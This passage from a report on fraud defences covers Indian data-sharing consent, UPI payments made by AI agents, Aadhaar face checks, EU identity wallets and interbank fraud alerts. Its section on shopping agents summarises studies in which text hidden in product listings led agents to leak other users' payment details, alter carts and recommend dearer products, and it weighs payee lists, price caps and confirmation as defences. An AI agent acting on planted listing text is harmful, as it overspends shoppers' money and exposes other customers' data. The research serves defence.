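In the earlier example, a lender wants to see a woman's bank statements. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) sets out the process in directions dated 28 November, which replaced its earlier rules. An Account Aggregator carries the lender's request to her bank and brings the records back. Only firms that a financial regulator supervises may request data, which excludes an ordinary shop or app developer. Insurers, fund managers, pension record-keepers and the network that handles sales-tax returns can supply data in the same way as the bank.

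The aggregator shows her the request and creates a standard consent record, which contains:

- her identity
- the type of information and the purpose of collecting it
- the recipient
- the dates on which the consent begins and expires
- an address that must receive a notice whenever someone uses the consent
- the aggregator's identity and signature.

Before a customer approves data sharing, the aggregator must tell her what the consent record will contain and how she can complain. It must also identify her properly, but the directions let the aggregator choose the method. In practice, it relies largely on her phone and a passcode.

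Her bank then checks that the consent is valid, that the requested dates and use match it, and that the request comes from a genuine aggregator. It signs the records digitally and sends them in real time. The aggregator confirms the lender's identity before passing them on, and the lender may use them only as the consent record allows.

The consent ends on its expiry date unless she withdraws it sooner. She can also withdraw part of it, for example to stop sharing one account, and the aggregator then sends the bank a new record. Withdrawal prevents further releases, but the lender keeps the statements it already has. The directions do not expressly require the lender to delete them, though data-protection law may.

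### What the aggregator can see

An aggregator must not keep the financial records it carries, use them for its own purposes or handle payments. It also must not ask for customers' bank passwords or PINs, so a thief who broke into an aggregator should find no stored bank statements or login details for bank accounts.

Legal commentators go further, with SCC Online calling aggregators "blind conduits" and Legal Wires saying that they carry encrypted data they cannot read. The directions ban storage but do not require that an aggregator be unable to read the data, and they define its business as including "consolidating, organizing and presenting" information. Whether an aggregator can read the data therefore depends on the encryption.

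An aggregator must keep a record of consents so that each customer can look up every consent she has given and every firm that received her data. Even without bank balances, these records could reveal that she had approached four lenders in a month, which would be useful to a criminal looking for people in financial trouble.

### What a valid consent record proves

The consent record shows that the aggregator received an approval it attributed to the customer. Only the aggregator has to sign the record, so anyone who checks it later relies on the aggregator having identified her correctly. Even if it did, the record cannot show whether she understood the request or was following a scammer's instructions.

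In its *Consent Guidelines*, the industry alliance Sahamati recommends that consent screens use everyday language, offer a choice of Indian languages, show bank logos, require a deliberate action to approve and let customers leave without approving. These features should help confused customers understand the request, but they would do little if a caller has already told the customer what to press.

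The rule on recipients offers more protection against deception, because a scammer cannot name himself as the recipient of the statements. He could still apply for a loan in the victim's name and persuade her to approve the lender's request, and her genuine statements would make his application more convincing. An aggregator may also send records to the customer herself. Someone who had taken over her phone number, as the Ahmedabad group allegedly did to the businessman, might be able to collect them.

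The public accounts of the Ahmedabad, Uttar Pradesh and Delhi frauds mention no misuse of an Account Aggregator. This is only weak evidence that the system is safe, because an approval obtained by deception leaves the same record as an honest one. The Airtel episode of 2017 shows the same weakness, although it did not involve an aggregator. Customers' genuine fingerprints were used to open bank accounts they had not asked for.

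### UPI payments inside ChatGPT and Claude

A customer asked to share data can at least see who will receive which data, but a customer who lets an AI agent make payments may approve a spending limit before knowing what the agent will buy.

On 9 October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, announced a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay for payments inside ChatGPT. Razorpay (2025) names Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank as partners and the online grocer BigBasket as one of the first merchants. In its example, a user asks for the ingredients of a curry, ChatGPT offers products from BigBasket's catalogue, and the user confirms once to place the order. Razorpay explained in a blog post that users approve a spending limit in advance instead of entering a PIN or passcode for each purchase.

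The announcement gave no limits in rupees, but the pilot uses two UPI tools that have their own:

- **Reserve Pay** lets a customer set money aside for a merchant. According to Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* documentation, the customer can block up to 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days with one PIN entry, and the merchant can then take several payments without further authentication.
- **UPI Circle** lets an account holder delegate payments to another person, a device or a piece of software. A legal summary published by Mondaq covers NPCI's October 2025 rules for devices and software, which set a maximum of 5,000 rupees a payment and 15,000 rupees a month. In the first 24 hours the total cannot exceed 5,000 rupees. The software can pay only merchants in India, not individuals.

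An account holder can link up to five devices or programs through UPI Circle. If all five had the full allowance of 15,000 rupees a month, the combined limit would be 75,000 rupees a month.

With Reserve Pay, the user's bank verifies her PIN when it blocks the money, but it does not verify her later "yes" in the chat. The user therefore relies on the assistant and the merchant to charge only for orders she confirmed.

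The outcome of the ChatGPT pilot is unclear. By August 2026, Razorpay's *Agentic Payments Suite* page listed payments inside AI assistants as "Live in Beta", Reserve Pay as live and UPI Circle as "Coming soon", but did not name ChatGPT. A similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude began in February 2026 with a small group of users, who could order from Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto. According to Razorpay (2026), a user in that pilot approves one spending limit for each merchant.

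Other services give the agent more freedom. In June 2026 the payment company Pine Labs launched P3P, a protocol that lets the customer authorise once, after which the agent "browses, selects, negotiates, and pays". ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) reports that P3P's first user was Gullak, a platform where an agent can buy digital gold when its price reaches a target.

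### India's delayed national protocol

NPCI has also been developing a common system for registering AI agents and checking what each may spend. *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report from 1 September, says the system would let agents make small payments without approval for each one, and that groceries were a likely first use. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) adds that later uses might include investment orders at set prices, and that the limits on Reserve Pay could change.

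The launch was due on 10 September at a financial technology conference in Mumbai, but NPCI postponed it the night before. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the launch still needed clearance from the Reserve Bank. The newspaper's unnamed sources expected the remaining work to take a few months. The unresolved questions included how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes wrong. NPCI did not respond to the newspaper, and the Reserve Bank appears not to have approved the launch by early December.

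### How text can mislead an agent

A conventional payment program keeps commands separate from data, so text in a product description cannot change what it does. An AI agent reads the user's request, product descriptions and other agents' messages as text, and may treat a sentence from any of them as an instruction. Prompt injection is the deliberate use of this weakness. It is direct if the person using the agent types the misleading text, and indirect if the text is in a web page or document that the agent reads. Indirect injection is the greater danger to an honest shopper, who may never see the text that changed the agent's behaviour.

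### What Google's payment protocol signs

Most published tests of agent payments concern Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which first appeared in 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use it. If the user is present, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the final order, and the user then sees the details on a trusted screen and approves them. The signed mandates include a hash of the order, which is a short code computed from its contents. If the merchant changed the price or an item afterwards, the order would no longer match the hash and would fail the check.

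If the user will be absent, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a budget or a list of permitted sellers. The agent signs the individual purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check it against her conditions. Google added this option in April 2026.

In both cases the signatures protect the order from later changes but do not cover the text that led the agent to choose it. AP2's security document, quoted in a study by Louck, Dvir and Stulman discussed below, states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on the user's conditions to limit the damage.

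### Tests of shopping agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) describes an early test of the protocol. The researchers built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never favoured an irrelevant product. When the researchers hid instructions in one description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request.

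The researchers also acted as a malicious user and obtained other customers' details in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent. The first result is clearer, but a high ranking did not guarantee a purchase, because the user still had to approve the cart in this version of AP2.

A larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), followed in September. It tested the sample software that Google publishes for AP2, using 51 fictional users and a dishonest merchant who controlled only the text of a product listing. The study tried three attacks on small Gemini models of the kind the software uses.

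| Effect of the merchant's text | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches another user's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| The cart contains an added item, a changed price or a wrong total | 50 | 56% |
| The agent recommends a more expensive product | 90 | 73% |

The researchers improved the wording over several rounds and reported the results from the last one. In the first round, the first attack worked in only 32 per cent of trials and the second attack in 14 per cent. The reported figures therefore indicate what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often a casual attempt would work. Attackers can usually persist, since testing a sentence on a model costs very little.

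The third attack is the hardest to prevent because it makes a plausible claim about the products and lets the agent draw its own conclusion, without giving it any instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore commands from strangers, but a shopping agent that ignored all claims in product listings would be useless. Success rates across 17 Google models ranged from 23 to 73 per cent, and the more capable models were not reliably safer. The attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product. A model can therefore resist the attack, at least with this wording.

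Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant, in a test that involved product recommendations but no payments. When they pasted the misleading sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. The filter apparently screened typed input much more strictly than web content.

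Other weaknesses lie outside the product text. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 possible threats to AP2, including faults in the tools that agents share, and rated eight as high risk. Their score averages a standard measure of severity with a measure of how much the agent's autonomy adds, then reduces the result by 3 per cent because nobody had seen the attack in real use. One threat, misleading text that reaches the agent before the user signs, scored 8.3 and 6.5:

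> (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

High risk begins at 7.0, so a slightly different judgement about autonomy would have moved this threat into the medium band. The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats, but on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. None of the three studies documents a theft from a real customer.

### Payee lists and spending caps

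A signed mandate proves that somebody authorised a transaction and that nobody altered it afterwards. This would help against a thief who changes payment instructions in transit, but not if the agent was misled before anyone signed. An Account Aggregator's consent record has the same limit.

Conditions attached to the mandate give more protection. Louck and colleagues collected corrupted purchases that 27 models made after reading misleading text, then checked them against two conditions that AP2 already supports: a list of permitted payees and a maximum price.

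| Corrupted purchase | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money redirected to another payee | 634 | The payee list blocked all |
| Price raised above the displayed one | 534 | A maximum at the displayed price blocked all |
| Unrequested item added, same total | 597 | The maximum price blocked none |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight maximum blocked all, but a generous one did not |

The researchers added their own check, which compares the cart with the products the agent was shown and catches the extra items. These checks simply compare names and sums, so clever wording cannot override a refusal. But they work only if someone fills in the conditions, and Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty.

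India's limits provide some of this protection by default. Because Reserve Pay ties the money to one merchant, a misled agent might order the wrong groceries but should not be able to send the reserved money to a mule account. The 10,000-rupee maximum is also far below the average loss of 316,000 rupees that victims of digital arrest scams reported in early 2026.

A payment cap limits each user's loss but not the attacker's total income. If one misleading listing made 10,000 agents overspend by 300 rupees each, the seller would take an extra 3 million rupees while every payment stayed well below the cap. Each additional victim would cost the seller nothing. To detect this, a platform would have to notice the pattern across many customers, most of whom would never complain about 300 rupees.

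### Fresh approval and liability

The remaining option is to ask the user again when something looks unusual. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that requires confirmation if the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. It flagged all 68 purchases that the third attack had corrupted, but it also interrupted legitimate shoppers. Of 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule triggered a confirmation for all 16 that gave no budget and for none of the eight that did.

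The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic, because a purchase based on misleading information would presumably also pass if it stayed within a generous budget. The rule also misses a dishonest seller whose product is the cheapest.

Frequent confirmation requests would interrupt payments on services that advertise uninterrupted payment, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Requests make more sense for a first payment to a new merchant or an unusually large order. They should come from the bank or the payment app and show the seller and the price, since a misled agent might describe its purchase inaccurately.

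Industry speakers in October emphasized verifying agents' identities and permissions more, according to Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026). Verification would stop an impostor's software from posing as a customer's assistant, but it would not have stopped the attacks in these studies, in which the agent was genuine and had permission to shop.

Someone also has to bear the loss when these checks fail. Suppose an agent buys a blender for 4,000 rupees instead of a suitable one for 2,500 because of a false claim in the listing. The user approved the spending limit, the AI company's model chose the blender, the payment firm followed a valid instruction and the seller wrote the claim. Each can blame another, and 1,500 rupees is too little to take to court, so who bears the loss will depend on the default rule. According to Apetrei, NPCI plans a liability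 framework, but it has not published the terms.

A signed mandate could be used against the user in such a dispute, much as Brazilian banks have used selfies to show that pensioners agreed to loans. If the seller's claim was false, it would be fairer to make the seller repay, but the user would have to show what the agent had read, which an AP2 mandate does not record. NPCI's planned audit trails would help settle more of these disputes if they kept a copy of the listing as well as the payment.

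## Defending identity: stronger face checks and device-held credentials

Spending caps and payee lists limit the loss when a payment goes wrong. Governments are also trying to make it harder to impersonate someone. India is strengthening Aadhaar's central face matching. The European Union is building a digital wallet that keeps a signed credential on the user's device, so an impostor would need the device and a way to unlock it. India has also begun to offer signed credentials, so the two designs may be used side by side.

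### UIDAI's search for better detection

In October 2025, six months before the Ahmedabad arrests, UIDAI (2025) invited start-ups to build software to detect photos, videos, masks, deepfakes and morphs (blends of two people's faces), both at enrolment and in everyday checks. It set universities a parallel challenge on presentation attacks. UIDAI wanted detection to work in real time or close to it, on different phones and for different groups of people, and it preferred passive checks, which require no action from the user.

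The preference for passive systems has a drawback. In the US government's tests, they generally missed more attacks than active ones, although they rejected fewer genuine people. The announcement doesn't mention injection attacks. Applications closed in mid-November 2025, and UIDAI does not appear to have announced any winners.

UIDAI has also used AI to protect enrolment. UIDAI's *The Invisible Shield* (2026) describes new fingerprint, face and iris models, developed with a research institute in Hyderabad, to detect people who have enrolled twice. By February 2026 UIDAI had finished this improved comparison in several states. Other software reads the documents that applicants submit and checks them against the issuing body's records through DigiLocker. This check should hinder groups like the one in Uttar Pradesh that allegedly used forged papers, but it would not have helped in Ahmedabad,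 where changing the phone number required no document.

In March 2026 UIDAI launched its first structured bug bounty, a programme that pays security researchers for reporting flaws. It chose 20 researchers to examine systems including its website, its myAadhaar portal and its QR-code app (UIDAI, 2026). Those are sensible targets for preventing a break-in like the Mexican one. But the announcement doesn't mention face authentication or the operators' update kits, both of which the Ahmedabad group allegedly exploited.

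### Face checks on the banks' own servers

In September 2026, UIDAI released face-check software that works without a separate UIDAI app running in the background on the customer's phone. Earlier checks required that app, according to Business Standard's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar face authentication software for banks, fintechs* (2026). IANS reports that the software came with a test environment where a bank's developers can rehearse the process, including spoofing attempts and invalid digital signatures, before customers use it.

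UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, also said that banks and other partners would be able to run authentication on their own servers instead of sending every request to UIDAI. One purpose is to help Indians abroad who have been unable to use the service because of UIDAI's geographical restrictions. Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026) reports that each bank would be responsible for securing its own process, and that any exposure at a bank would not extend to UIDAI's central systems.

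This protects the central database but not necessarily the customer, who can lose just as much if an impostor gets past her bank's server. Neither Free Press Journal nor News On AIR's *UIDAI launches new software to simplify Aadhaar Authentication* (2026) explains where a bank would get the photograph for the comparison. If banks kept copies, thieves would have many more places to steal them from.

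Local checks could also weaken the limit on repeated attempts. Suppose that each bank counted only its own failures, and that the check missed 1.7 per cent of attacks, like the best passive system in the US tests. An attacker who tried once at each of 50 banks would have about a 58 per cent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent:

> 1 − (1 − 0.017)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.58

If the banks shared a limit of three attempts for each Aadhaar number, the chance would be about 5 per cent. UIDAI could count the attempts without handling the face images itself.

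### What outsiders can confirm

Nearly all public information about these defences comes from UIDAI. According to IANS, UIDAI's face check has handled more than five billion transactions for nearly 200 organisations since 2021. That is good evidence that the system copes with heavy use, but it does not show how many impostors got through. A minister told the Parliament of India that face authentication has "liveness detection features", but did not say how well they work. Mishra, who called fraud detection a "cat-and-mouse game" in Rediff's *How UIDAI Is Using AI To Outsmart Aadhaar Fraudsters* (2026), said that UIDAI sees hundreds of attacks every day and has safeguards.

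Some Indian suppliers have been independently tested. Biometric Update reports that HyperVerge, which won a face-authentication challenge run by the government's IndiaAI programme, had taken part in the 2024 US tests and in NIST's face-matching evaluations. Those results apply only to HyperVerge's products, not to UIDAI's own software.

UIDAI has shown that it can run a competitive test. Its 2025 biometric benchmarking contest attracted 2,106 applications, and Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, won. It did not cover faces, but UIDAI (2025) said that contests for faces and irises would follow. A contest for suppliers would not measure the deployed system, though. The most useful thing UIDAI could publish is the missed-attack and false-alarm rates of its own face check, measured by an outside laboratory on both cheap and expensive phones, with injection attacks included.

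### The biometric lock

The biometric lock that police recommended after the Ahmedabad arrests covers fingerprints, face and irises, and the holder can remove it through the Aadhaar app, according to Madhyamam's *UIDAI launches full version of new Aadhaar app*. Its protection therefore depends on how hard it is for an impostor to remove. To set up the app, a user enters an Aadhaar number, chooses a SIM card, passes a face check and sets a six-digit PIN, according to UIDAI (2026). Someone who steals an unlocked phone therefore still needs the PIN. But a person who has lost her phone must set up the app again on a new one. If a face check lets her do this while her biometrics are locked, an impostor with her SIM and a fake of her face might be able to as well. Otherwise, she needs another way to regain access, such as visiting a centre.

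The lock is also less convenient for people who rely on biometric checks. A businessman who seldom uses his fingerprint can leave the lock on with little inconvenience, but a pensioner who uses a face check each year to prove she is alive, or a villager who withdraws cash with a fingerprint, would have to unlock their biometrics each time and remember to lock them again.

### How a wallet credential works

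A digital wallet credential relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The holder uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Working out the private key from the public one should take more computation than anyone can do.

Suppose a woman in Lisbon sets up a European wallet. She must first prove who she is, for example by letting her phone read the chip in her identity card. The wallet creates a pair of keys. The issuer, a state-recognised body, then signs a statement containing her name, her date of birth and her public key. If anyone changed a single letter of the statement, the issuer's signature would no longer match.

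Her private key stays in hardware designed to prevent copying, such as a chip in her phone or a separate smart card. Some wallets instead keep the keys in secure hardware at a data centre, which her phone contacts when it needs a signature. Wherever the key is kept, she has to approve its use, usually with a PIN, a fingerprint or her face. A face used in this way only unlocks her own wallet.

When a customer opens a bank account, the bank sends her digital wallet a request that includes a new random number. The wallet shows her who is asking and for what. If she agrees, it sends the issuer's statement and a signature on the random number. The issuer can sign a separate hash of each detail in the statement, which lets her show her date of birth without revealing her address.

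The bank checks the issuer's signature, checks whether the issuer has cancelled the credential, and uses the public key in the statement to check the signature on the random number. The signature on the random number shows that her key was used in this exchange. A thief who had copied the statement could not produce this signature, and replaying yesterday's exchange would fail because the random number has changed.

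A copied face is therefore not enough. The bank never compares the wallet's owner with a photograph, so a criminal can't use even a perfect video of her to pass its check. He would need her phone and its PIN, or would have to persuade her to approve the request herself. This removes the advantage that AI allegedly gave the Ahmedabad group, of needing only a stranger's picture.

The key on the device provides this protection. If a signed credential isn't linked to a key on the phone, a copy works as well as the original, and the person checking it has to compare the photograph with the face in front of them, as with a paper card. Biometric Update reports that the Aadhaar app already lets people share selected details from a signed Aadhaar credential, and that UIDAI has shortlisted six teams to prototype services that use such credentials.

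### A deadline that nearly every country will miss

EU law requires each member state to offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the first detailed rules, which entered into force on 24 December 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide by Estonia's information system authority (RIA). The deadline is therefore 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three countries had delivered a wallet and that the other 24 would miss the deadline.

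Little had changed by late autumn. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a wallet supplier's tracker, listed three wallets in production on 26 October, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. It covers 37 jurisdictions, including some outside the EU. A public pilot can be very small. For example, 57 residents of two cities tested the first version of the Dutch wallet. On 2 December a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he expected the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

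A document from the Council of the EU gives a more positive assessment of the wallet. It reviewed 42 recommendations on digital policy and found "significant progress" only on the wallet, because every member state was developing one. This rating measures effort, so a country can make significant progress even if it has no wallet for its citizens to install.

Compatibility is another problem, because a Portuguese wallet has to work at a Finnish bank. The European Commission arranged tests between different countries' systems, but fewer than a quarter of member states took part with a working wallet application. Biometric Update reports that 74 per cent of 570 tests between participants succeeded, but only 44 per cent of 101 tests against the reference implementation, the public software that shows how a wallet should work. Some teams' systems may have worked together because both teams misread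 the standard in the same way. Most compatibility failures would stop honest users without letting in dishonest ones, but a bank that receives many failed checks may fall back on a selfie.

The Commission is also still developing the requirements for certifying wallets, Daily Baltic reports. This matters more for security than the missed date does. Manaila and Tullis explain in an article for Identity Week that a state can build its own wallet, appoint a provider or recognise an independent one. A Finnish bank therefore relies on certification to know that a wallet from an unfamiliar company protects its keys properly. The Luxembourg government (2025), describing lessons from a large pilot called POTENTIAL, concluded that security depends on governance, certification and liability rules as well as technology. On that view, a few months' delay is better than launching on time with weak certification.

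### The two designs against the same failures

The frauds in India, Brazil and Mexico suggest four failures that designers of any national identity system should expect. The table lists stolen and replaced phones separately because the designs differ most in those two cases.

| Failure | Central face matching | Device-held credential |
|---|---|---|
| False face | Can succeed at any service that accepts the check | Fails in everyday use, but may work at enrolment or recovery |
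| Corrupt operator | Can alter the record that later checks rely on | Can arrange a valid credential for an impostor |
| Stolen phone | Gives the thief passcodes, but not the owner's face | Gives the thief little without the PIN or biometric |
| Replaced phone | The owner can use the new phone at once | The owner needs a new credential |
| Breached register | Stolen photographs can help criminals make fakes | Stolen records contain no private keys, but a stolen issuer key would allow forgery |

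Wallets are most effective against false faces because they give an attacker far fewer chances to use one. An attacker can try a false face against central matching at every login, loan application and account opening, but against a wallet it is useful only when somebody creates or replaces a credential. Because that happens rarely, the issuer can make its checks much stricter than a bank can at every login.

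Neither design copes well with a corrupt operator. In Ahmedabad, the operator's sign-off allegedly helped put a criminal's phone number on a genuine record. A dishonest clerk at a wallet issuer could similarly approve an impostor, whose credential would then pass every cryptographic check, because those checks confirm only that the issuer signed it. The victim may still get a warning, because her own credential would remain on her phone and the issuer could alert her there whenever anyone created a second one. The businessman in Ahmedabad lost the phone number that would have received such a warning.

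UIDAI's system and European wallets also differ in what a thief gains by copying a register. UIDAI's photographs would be ideal material for fooling its face check, while a register behind a European wallet would give the thief names and addresses but no keys that open anyone's wallet.

Theft of the issuer's signing key is a greater danger. A thief could use it to create a valid credential for any citizen, without needing a fake face or a corrupt clerk. The Mexican intruder reportedly sought the private keys behind that country's electronic signatures. Issuers can keep signing keys in isolated hardware. If a key is stolen anyway, they can cancel everything signed with it, but the affected citizens would then need new credentials. A data centre that holds many users' keys has a similar weakness, because a single intrusion could affect all of them.

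### Enrolment and recovery

A wallet is only as trustworthy as the identity check made when its holder enrols. *9 months to the EUDI Wallet* (2026), published by Namirial, a company that sells digital identity services, argues that the first real test will be whether countries can enrol citizens simply, securely and in large numbers. The Commission published separate rules on enrolment in April 2026. Reading the chip in an identity card is a strong basis for enrolment, because the card has its own key and officials have normally met its holder. Relying instead on a selfie and a photograph of a document brings back the weaknesses that the US tests found in both.

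Recovery raises the same problem much more often. People lose, break and replace phones, and a key that nobody can copy can't be moved to the new one. Suppose 80 million people in a country had wallets and each replaced their phone every three years. The issuer would have to create about 27 million new credentials a year, or 73,000 a day. With that many to replace, the issuer would be tempted to let users recover a wallet with a quick face check and a passcode.

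That would undo much of the benefit. A criminal with a good fake could report the victim's phone lost, pass the face check and receive a new credential on his own phone. The victim's old credential might stop working, making her look like the impostor. Police allege that something close to this happened with the phone number in Ahmedabad.

Recovery therefore needs at least as strong a check as enrolment. An identity card with a chip is a good basis for that check because it is separate from the phone, unless both were stolen together. The issuer can also notify the old device and wait a day or two before the new credential becomes valid for loans and new accounts. Central face matching avoids these steps because it accepts the user's face from any phone. That convenience is a serious argument for it, but a criminal also relies on being able to use any phone.

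I expect device-held credentials to be much better against large-scale remote impersonation, provided the process for recovering them is strict. With lax recovery, they keep that advantage only between one recovery and the next.

### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Wallets replace trust in face matching with trust in cryptography, and there is now more reason to question that trust. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had revealed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they saw no immediate threat to the public.

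They also said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These newer methods use different mathematics, and cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be right if the weaknesses take time to exploit or affect only some systems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether the flaws affect elliptic-curve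 mathematics, which Bitcoin's signatures rely on.

That gap matters for identity because digital credentials commonly use elliptic-curve signatures too. No public evidence shows that the findings break these signatures. If they did, an attacker could calculate an issuer's private key from its public key, which the issuer has to publish so that others can check its signatures. The attacker could then forge credentials for anybody, without a break-in that the issuer might notice.

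Signatures need a different response from encrypted secrets, which a criminal can store today and read years later if the encryption fails. A forged credential works only while somebody still accepts the old kind of signature, so a country can end the danger by reissuing credentials and setting a date after which nobody accepts the old ones. Short validity periods make this easier. A five-year credential issued in December 2026 would remain in use until the end of 2031 unless it was replaced.

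The change would still be awkward. Issuers, wallets and every bank or office that checks credentials would need new software, and the secure chips in some older phones may not support the new methods. The signatures are also larger, with the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, taking 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A QR code holds at most 2,953 bytes, so an ML-DSA signature would leave very little room for a name, a date of birth and a photograph.

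Europe's delay helps, because it is easier to change the method before most citizens have a credential. The certification requirements are unfinished and could include a rule that every wallet be able to switch algorithms without a complete redesign. India has the same task. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'* that UIDAI's chairman has mentioned post-quantum cryptography among its future security measures. Central face matching has this problem too, because it uses cryptography to protect the pictures on their way to the server and to show that the answer came from UIDAI.

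### People whom the designs leave out

Central face matching and wallets exclude different people. A villager with no phone can use Aadhaar through a shopkeeper's device, because she needs only her face or finger. A wallet normally requires a fairly recent smartphone that the user controls. Free Press Journal reported that the Aadhaar app was approaching 60 million downloads in September 2026, which is about 4 per cent of the 1.44 billion identities in the database. That figure shows how far India is from being able to rely on phones alone, though it doesn't measure how many people could use the app, since some have never needed it.

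The Aadhaar app can hold up to five family members' profiles, Madhyamam reports, which helps a household with one smartphone. But sharing a phone gives whoever controls it some power over the others' identities, and victims sometimes need protection from a relative.

Face checks exclude people whom the software wrongly rejects. UIDAI's new software is "designed to work across consumer smartphones", but that is only an aim, and the US researchers found large differences between three expensive phone models. With a wallet, each service doesn't have to repeat the face comparison, so a person who has trouble with these checks has to pass them only at enrolment and recovery. If she fails then, she has no credential at all.

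A chip card could help both groups. It needs no battery or screen, and it can hold a private key, so a copied face is no use against it. RIA says that Estonia's wallet will be voluntary and that people can keep using an identity card or Mobile ID, which stores keys on a SIM card. Governments that rejected cards because of their cost might reconsider now that false faces are so cheap to make. At the old estimate of 100 rupees each, cards for everyone in the Aadhaar database would cost about 144 billion rupees, not including readers.

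Some people will still need help from staff in person. An employee can examine worn fingerprints, question someone whose face has changed after an illness, or notice when a relative is answering for a frightened old man. Criminals can also bribe staff for any exception that staff are able to grant. Closing service counters would remove that risk, but it would shut out the people who depend on them and leave recovery to remote face checks, which criminals are learning to fool.

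It makes more sense to keep the counters and limit what one employee can do alone. UIDAI could require a second official who works elsewhere to approve each new phone number, and send a warning to the old number before the change takes effect. The businessman in Ahmedabad still had his old phone, so a warning could have reached him before the group borrowed in his name. Someone who really has lost her phone would have to wait a day or two for her passcodes. During that time, a ration shop or hospital should accept another proof of identity so that a delay meant to stop fraudulent loans doesn't keep her from getting food or treatment.

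## Defending payments: shared fraud warnings, delays and refunds

A criminal who gets past an identity check, or persuades a customer to complete it, still has to move the money out of reach. That gives banks another chance to limit the loss. They can warn each other about suspicious accounts, hold a payment before it leaves, or refund the victim afterwards.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) reviewed several of these measures in April. According to RBI's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), account takeover is now "negligible" and most fraud on India's digital payments is authorised payment fraud. The paper gives no breakdown to support this, and cases like the one in Ahmedabad might not count as account takeover, because the group allegedly opened new accounts. But if RBI is broadly right, better face checks and digital wallets would prevent only a small part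 of the losses.

### Sharing warnings between banks

Suppose a pensioner sends her savings to a man posing as a police officer. Her bank can see that the payment is unusual for her, but not that the recipient opened his account last week or that three other pensioners have paid into it since this morning. The recipient's bank can see both, but knows nothing about her. Once the money moves to a third bank, neither of the first two can follow it.

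India has set up a company, the India Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation (IDPIC), to combine banks' information about fraud. In July the finance minister told parliament that it would send banks fraud alerts in real time, according to The Pioneer's *Govt sets up India Digital Payment Intelligence Corp to contain cyber frauds* (2026). In September an RBI deputy governor said that it was running as a pilot in eight banks but gave no results, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds*.

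The prototype platform described in RBI's April paper would calculate a new risk score for the recipient of each payment and send it to the payer's bank before the money leaves. The bank could then allow the payment, hold it or warn the customer. The law firm AMLEGALS expects the corporation to connect India's existing fraud tools, not replace them.

An RBI subsidiary built MuleHunter.AI in 2024 to help banks find mule accounts. The consultancy EY reports that 26 banks have deployed it. That figure doesn't measure how many mule accounts the tool finds or how many honest customers it flags.

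NPCI, which runs UPI, is testing a model that tracks stolen money between accounts. NPCI can trace more transfers than any single bank because payments between banks pass through its network. Free Press Journal's *NPCI Pilots AI Model To Track Stolen Money In Real-Time* reported in June 2026 that the pilot had begun and that the system was "significantly reducing losses". The article gives no figures, and a pilot that had just started is very unlikely to have shown this. Tracing also becomes much harder once a thief withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency.

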